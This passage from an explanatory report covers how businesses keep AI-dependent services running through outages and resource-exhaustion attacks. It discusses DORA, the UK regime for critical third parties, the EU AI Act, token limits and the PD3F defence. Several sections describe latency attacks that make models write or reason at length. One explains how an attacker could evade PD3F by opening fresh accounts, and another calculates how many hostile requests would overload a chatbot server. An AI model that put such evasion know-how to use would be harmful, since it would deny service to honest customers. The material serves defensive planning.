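A bank that loses its fraud model can let payments through unchecked, refuse them or fall back on simpler rules. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the bank loses the full amount of each fraud, and wrongly refusing an honest customer costs it $2. Letting a payment through then costs the bank an average of one-thousandth of its value, so refusing is cheaper only for payments above about $2,000. Criminals may attempt more fraud if they learn of the outage, and an attacker who caused it would know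 about it before anyone else. If the share of fraudulent payments rises to one in 100, that threshold falls to about $200.

These checks would not necessarily stop if a chatbot company failed. Many fraud models are small classifiers that banks or their payment processors run themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of firms' uses of AI.

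### Dependence on a few suppliers

Regulators worry more about many banks losing the same AI model than about one bank losing its own. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main dangers of AI in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its follow-up report in October 2025 found that national authorities were only beginning to monitor this dependence and lacked much of the data they needed.

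In the British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. The three suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services and 44% for models. These shares give only a rough idea of how concentrated the market is, because they don't measure spending or computing, or show how many critical services would stop if one supplier failed. They also leave out suppliers that firms use without knowing it, such as the data centre behind a model.

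In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that a disruption at a widely used AI supplier could be a systemic risk. It was especially concerned about cases where firms can't switch suppliers quickly.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) went further, criticising the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, for a "wait-and-see" approach. Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK's AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive* reports that the committee also objected to the lack of cyber and market stress tests designed for AI. The committee had collected 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*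 (2026).

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) agreed that AI would have broad and lasting effects on finance but disagreed that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Officials also stressed in their replies that existing rules already require financial firms to manage risks from technology, including AI.

### The EU's rules for financial firms

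The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its definition of a technology service is broad enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet, although the act does not single out AI. The strictest duties cover "critical or important" functions, those whose failure would seriously damage a firm's finances or its ability to keep operating.

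For these functions, a bank must have an exit plan for each outside supplier. It has to identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and operations, and test the plan. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. These requirements protect a bank when a supplier ends a contract, but they do little in a sudden outage. They might not have helped in June 2026 either, when a government order made Anthropic withdraw two models immediately.

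DORA's business continuity rules cover sudden failures. A bank must have plans for keeping its critical functions going and test those plans at least once a year. It must also test the systems behind those functions every year, and regulators can require large firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The Act does not require any of these tests to include inputs that make a model write or reason for too long, so a bank could pass them without testing for this kind of attack.

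Before signing a contract, a bank must also consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on closely connected suppliers. These checks cover the bank's own reliance on a few suppliers and don't make it responsible for its competitors having chosen the same supplier.

To address that problem, DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. They published the first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also AI developers. Companies known mainly for their models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, are not on it. A bank that uses Claude therefore has a designated supplier if it gets the model through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic.

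Once a company is designated, the authorities can demand information from it, inspect it and fine it for refusing to cooperate. They can recommend changes but cannot order the company to make them. If it ignores a serious recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service, even though the rules are meant to prevent banks from losing it.

### The UK's critical third parties

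Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Parliament created the powers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates the companies after consulting the regulators. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that the Treasury had designated none by January 2026, although Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud expected to be designated. The Treasury Committee wrote that it was "not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow".

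The Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, but it did not promise to include any AI developer. If the first designations leave out AI developers, those that sell models directly to banks will remain outside the regime.

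A designated company has to test its resilience, report serious incidents to the regulators and show how it would recover. Designation doesn't relieve banks of their own duties. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set themselves. A bank that has decided its customers can do without payments for two hours must be able to restore payments in that time, even if the fault lies with a supplier it doesn't control.

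### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with AI, but little of it covers keeping a model available. Its main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides whether a person can get a loan, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as many diagnostic tools.

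Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it robust and secure. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes redundancy optional, so the Act doesn't require a second model or set a maximum length of outage.

It is also uncertain whether Article 15 covers latency attacks. The article lists several attacks that a provider must guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". An input that only delays the answer doesn't cause a mistake. But the article also requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's performance, which the Act defines as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An emergency-triage system that answers after an hour hardly achieves its purpose, so a regulator could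 reasonably argue that this requirement covers latency attacks.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their original date.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security of high-risk systems such as loan scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
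| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Security of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must also protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU's code of practice for these companies mainly covers theft and unauthorised release of a model's parameters, and protecting the parameters does not prevent outages.

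The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it. Banks and hospitals can count as critical infrastructure. But an outage that ends after three hours is not irreversible in the ordinary sense of the word, so the simultaneous failure of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 would probably not have qualified. An outage that led to a patient's death could qualify under a separate part of the definition.

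These rules don't match how quickly each use needs a response. The Act classifies software that decides on loans as high-risk, although customers can usually wait a day for a decision, but specifically exempts fraud detection, which may have to finish within seconds. The exemption makes sense for a law concerned mainly with people's safety and rights, but it leaves the availability of fraud checks to DORA. DORA does not cover hospitals, which must follow NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and have backups and plans for continuing to operate.

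### Four companies behind one loan decision

Suppose a German bank buys loan-scoring software. The software company sends each application to another company's model, which runs in a third company's data centre. If the data centre fails, loan decisions stop. The table shows what the EU would require of each company once all the rules apply.

| Company | Under DORA | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
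| Bank | Stays fully responsible; needs continuity and exit plans if the function is critical | Must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the software company |
| Software company | Must accept the contract terms that DORA requires of the bank | Must make the system robust and secure |
| Model developer | Affected mainly through its contract with the software company | Must secure the model and its infrastructure if the model is among the most capable |
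| Data-centre operator | Under direct oversight if designated | Has no separate duty for merely hosting the model |

DORA therefore puts the main burden on the bank, which has the least control over the data centre. The bank can negotiate with the software company but has no contract with the model developer or the data-centre operator. If the function is critical, DORA requires the bank to consider the risks of a long chain of subcontractors and to record the important ones. But the bank can only record companies that its supplier tells it about, and a developer may move its models between data centres without telling customers.

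A large bank may be able to insist on advance notice of such changes, but a small one will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Direct oversight of suppliers would help small banks most, because a supervisor can ask a designated supplier questions that small banks can't.

An exit plan can fail for the same reason. The bank might name a second software company as its alternative, test the switch and satisfy its regulator, even though both companies depend on the same data centre, as Claude and Grok may have done on 3 September 2026. To find this out in advance, the bank would have to trace both companies' chains of suppliers and check them again whenever a supplier changed its model.

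## Limits, priorities and fallbacks that keep a service running

A bank that has traced its suppliers knows where it could lose access to a model, but it still has to keep working when that happens. Providers can limit how much work a request causes and choose whose requests run first. Customers can prepare for outages. The table compares the main protections against the failures described so far.

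| Failure | Protection | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flood | Filter in a network big enough to carry the flood | Well-formed requests for long answers |
| Very long answers or reasoning | Token limit for each request | Many requests that each stay under the limit |
| Full memory on a shared server | Memory limit for each customer | Attackers with several accounts |
| Agent caught in a long chain | Budget for the whole task | Many tasks that each stay within budget |
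| False objects in camera pictures | Limit on what enters the tracker, as in TrackShield | Extra work in earlier stages |
| Planted text that causes refusals | Check on who sent the text | Attackers using a trusted account |
| Failed supplier | Second provider on separate infrastructure | Faults in a supplier that both providers share |

### Where a limit has to sit

Gu and colleagues stress that a work budget has to limit what enters a resource-intensive stage, because limiting a stage's output protects only the stages after it.

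The duplicate filter in a car's camera system shows the difference between limiting what enters a step and limiting what leaves it. If an attacker creates 10,000 boxes that don't overlap, the filter makes about 50 million comparisons. Admitting only the 300 highest-scoring boxes reduces that to 44,850. If all 10,000 enter and only 300 may leave, the filter still makes 50 million comparisons, although the tracker after it receives at most 300 boxes. The filter could stop once it had kept 300 boxes, after about 3 million comparisons, but the version in the popular Ultralytics software processes every box and then shortens the list.

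One of the best-known results on camera attacks comes from EVADE. When the number of boxes allowed to leave the filter was lowered from 300 to 10, four attacks that had produced 152 to 300 boxes produced only 6 to 8. Gu and colleagues point out that this does not show the filter ran any faster. A limit of 10 would also discard real cars in heavy traffic.

In text generation, each token of output takes another pass through the model, so a limit on output length also limits the computation used to generate it. Processing the prompt needs a separate limit.

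### Which length controls guarantee a maximum

Only a limit that the serving program enforces guarantees a maximum output length. But if one limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, the model may reach it before giving an answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small open models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. On several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the attempts used up all the tokens before the model had written any code. In 94% of these failures, the model had started repeating itself.

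The team then cut off the reasoning earlier and made the model answer with the tokens that remained. This raised one model's average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and reduced another's average output from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900. The team picked the best cut-off for each model after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect a smaller gain.

Statistical stopping rules give a weaker kind of guarantee. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly measure how confident the model is while it reasons. Their program stops the reasoning when confidence is high, or when it is rising too slowly for the model to be likely to solve the problem. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and the method uses a sample of problems with known answers to set thresholds such that:

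P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the sample was misleading. The guarantee covers errors caused by stopping early, but not how long a request runs. A request that triggers neither threshold runs until it reaches a fixed maximum, so the operator still needs to enforce a limit. The guarantee also depends on later requests resembling the sample. When Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on short problems and tested them on long ones, the rule for giving up became less reliable. They did not test hostile requests, which an attacker could make unlike the sample.

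Training a model to be brief shortens its typical output but doesn't set a maximum. Gu and colleagues report that a method called CoT-Valve shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. An attacker can't remove this training by editing the prompt, but nobody has shown that it holds against a prompt designed to defeat it.

Instructions to be brief are the weakest control. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Such instructions can also reduce accuracy. When Twist and colleagues asked models to reason briefly, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points, although it had rarely run out of tokens before.

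A setting that looks like an enforced limit may be only a request. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set a ceiling of 1,024 reasoning tokens through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded the ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Customers who use such a setting should compare it with the token counts on their bill. *PACE* (2026), a planning system for robots, tells the model its budget and also enforces a limit by cutting off the reasoning at 1.2 times that amount.

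### Priorities, and attackers who adapt

A provider can also decide whose requests run first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, give each user a score that falls when the user's requests take much more time and computation than normal. Users with higher scores go first. The score also sets a limit on the length of each answer:

limit = L_min + (S ÷ S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

S is the user's current score, and S₀ is the score of a new user. L_max is the service's ordinary output limit, and L_min is twice the length of an average answer. Once an answer passes the user's limit, the program makes the end-of-sequence token more likely.

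The team tested PD3F on six open models and reports that, during an attack, it let ordinary users complete up to 500% more requests than they could on a server that handles requests strictly in order of arrival, and about 200% more than on one that takes users in turn. The researchers had the test server handle only one request at a time to make the defence as effective as possible. On such a server, one long answer holds up every other user, whereas a commercial server generates many answers at once.

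Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F against three existing attacks, none of which adapted to the defence. The formula suggests an easy way around it. A new user's score equals S₀, so the limit is L_max, which was 4,096 tokens in the tests. The program can lower the score only after it has measured a finished request, so an attacker who opened a new account for every request would always get the full 4,096 tokens.

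Scoring can also slow a service that nobody is attacking. Without an attack, PD3F cut the requests completed on the largest Llama model from 0.63 to 0.38 a minute, a 40% loss. On the other five models, the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 24% gain. The paper calls the results comparable, which is fair for those five but not for the largest Llama model.

### Whom limits hurt

PD3F has to judge which users look suspicious, and attackers can learn to look normal. A fixed limit needs little computation, and because it applies to everyone, it works even if the provider can't tell a hostile request from a legitimate one that is hard to answer. A prompt can also make a language model that screens for attacks write too much, so *SHIELD* (2026) gives its screening model a separate, strict token limit.

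These limits mean worse service for honest users with large or difficult requests. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 72% to 53%. The ordinary Phi-4, which doesn't reason at length, scored 79% with an average of 379 tokens. For easy questions, an overloaded provider could therefore do better by switching to a simpler model than by cutting a reasoning model short. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six reasoning models under limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that those with shorter reasoning tended to lose less accuracy.

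### Why separate limits don't protect a whole task

Suppose an agent may make 20 model calls, each limited to 4,000 tokens, and may start five helpers under the same rules. Even if the helpers can't start helpers of their own, the task can produce 480,000 tokens without breaking a limit.

To prevent this, the system has to keep one running total of usage for the whole task. *Agent libOS* (2026), a program for running agents, counts every model call toward the totals of the agent that made it and all the agents above it. Before each call, it reserves the most the call could use, and afterwards it records the actual amount. Without this reservation, five helpers could all see the same 10,000 remaining tokens and each use them. If a connection breaks and the true usage is unknown, the program records the maximum, which keeps the task within its limit but may end a legitimate task early.

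The right size for the budget is also hard to choose. *OTora* (2026), a paper on a method for attacking agents, warns that a tight budget stops legitimate long tasks, while a loose one leaves room for an attack that adds a little work at each of many steps. Limits can also leave whole stages uncovered. TrackShield, for example, protected a tracker's matching steps but not the appearance network before them. Gu and colleagues found no study that tested a defence against an attack passing through several different stages and measured both the resources used and the final outcome.

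### From a slow model to a failed chatbot

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether extra work for a model makes the service fail. The table applies them to an imaginary shop's support chatbot, which receives 15 questions a second and writes 50 tokens a second for each customer. An ordinary reply takes one second to look up information and four seconds to write 200 tokens.

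| Condition | In this chatbot |
|---|---|
| The stage's share of the normal time | Writing takes 4 of 5 seconds, or 80% |
| Slack before the deadline | Customers leave after 30 seconds, six times the normal wait |
| Existing limits | 4,000 tokens per answer |
| Accumulation | Questions wait in a queue of unlimited length |
| Sharing | The server can write 100 answers at once and normally writes 60 |
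| What happens to a late result | The page offers a contact form |

With these values, the deadline formula given earlier puts the danger point at 7.25 times the normal writing time, or 1,450 tokens. If writing took up a smaller share of the total time, the danger point would be higher. In an attack on a camera system called Groundswell, the number of boxes entering the duplicate filter rose about 188-fold, but the whole system took only 2.7 times as long.

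With the shop's limit of 4,000 tokens, a response can take up to 81 seconds. A limit of 1,000 would keep every response within 21 seconds, but a customer who needed a longer answer would get an incomplete one. Many operators set loose limits. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

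A slow answer to the attacker's own request harms nobody else unless it takes capacity from other customers. This server can write 40 more answers at once than it normally does, and the limit determines how few hostile requests are enough to use them up:

| Output limit (tokens) | Longest response | Hostile requests per second that fill the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 s | 2 |
| 4,000 | 81 s | 0.5 |
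| 16,000 | 321 s | 0.125 |

These figures ignore memory, which long answers could exhaust sooner.

If the attacker sends one request a second under the 4,000-token limit, customers and attacker together need 7,000 tokens a second, but the server can write only 5,000. After ten minutes, about 1.2 million tokens of work are waiting, and a new customer waits roughly four minutes. When the attack stops, the server needs about ten minutes to catch up. With a 1,000-token limit, the same attack would raise the load to 80% of capacity and leave no lasting backlog.

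A maximum queue length would prevent the four-minute wait by turning customers away. AESOP's traffic-camera experiment showed that a system that stays fast this way can lose most of its data.

The contact form limits the damage because a customer who gives up can still reach the shop. If the page instead resent the question after 30 seconds without cancelling the original, ordinary customers alone would generate 6,000 tokens of work a second, more than the server can handle, so the overload could continue after the attacker had left.

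### Retries and spending caps

Software that calls a model should retry slowly and only a few times. A program might wait 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, plus a random amount so that thousands of programs don't return at the same moment. If every retry fails, this adds at least 15 seconds of waiting. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them independently. If three layers each try four times, one failed request becomes 64 attempts. A company can cap retries at, say, 10% of its normal traffic, which would hold the chatbot's ordinary load at 66%.

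Spaced retries help with faults that last seconds, but not with an outage of several hours like that of 3 September 2026. Retries can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If an agent placed an order but the confirmation was lost, a retry may place the order again unless each request carries a unique number that the receiving system checks.

Spending caps can stop legitimate work as well as runaway agents. A single company-wide cap is the most dangerous kind, because one hijacked agent can use it up and stop all the others. With a separate cap for each use, an attack on the agent that sorts invoices leaves the support chatbot running. A cap can also take effect too late if the provider is slow to report usage, so the customer's own software should count tokens as it sends requests.

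### A second provider or a local model

A customer who keeps a second provider as a backup has to pay for the subscription, adapt instructions to another model, check its answers and keep both versions up to date. The backup can come from the same company, as Michigan Medicine's second dictation program did in 2017. But it fails if both services depend on the part that breaks, as Claude and Grok may have done on 3 September. It can also fail because too many people need it at once. Perplexity ran short of capacity while ChatGPT was down in June 2024.

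A customer's allowance with the second provider may also be too small. If a company normally sends 5% of its requests there and has bought only that much capacity, the backup can handle only about 5% of its work. Sending some real requests to the backup every day confirms that the connection works, but the company needs a test at full volume to find out whether the allowance is large enough.

An open-weight model on the customer's own machines does not depend on the provider. Twist and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, running each on one data-centre GPU. Most could handle short programming tasks without running out of tokens, but on harder problems several often produced nothing. All seven date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

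A company that uses a reasoning model in an emergency should limit or turn off its reasoning. Turning off reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's average output from about 11,000 tokens to 1,900, so the same GPU could serve several times as many people. However, it also makes models less accurate on difficult work. Qwen3-32B scored 25 to 30 points lower on competition programming problems without reasoning.

The customer also has to pay for hardware that may sit idle most of the year and for someone who can repair it. Local machines can fail too, as when disk failures and accidental shutdowns stopped the fracture-detection software at the Leipzig hospital. If the local model shares a building or network with the rest of the company's systems, one failure can take down both.

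### Practised manual work

People can keep working without a model if they still know how to do the work themselves. A manual plan also has to include the forms, permissions and contacts that staff need to finish a job, as the delayed patient transfer at Mass General Brigham showed.

The main drawback of working by hand is that it's slower. A team that handles 100 cases an hour with a model and 40 by hand would have 180 unfinished cases after a three-hour outage. If it could handle 20 extra cases an hour once the model returned, it would need nine hours to catch up. Staff should know beforehand which cases can't wait that long.

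Practice also takes time from ordinary work, but it is the only way to find out whether the figure of 40 is realistic. Staff may have lost some skill since they began using the model, though the evidence from the colonoscopy studies is mixed. A scheduled exercise can still make the result look too good, because people can put tasks off until it ends, as one participant in the South Korean diary study did. An unannounced drill on a busy day would be a better test, as long as staff can turn the model back on if a patient or customer is at risk.
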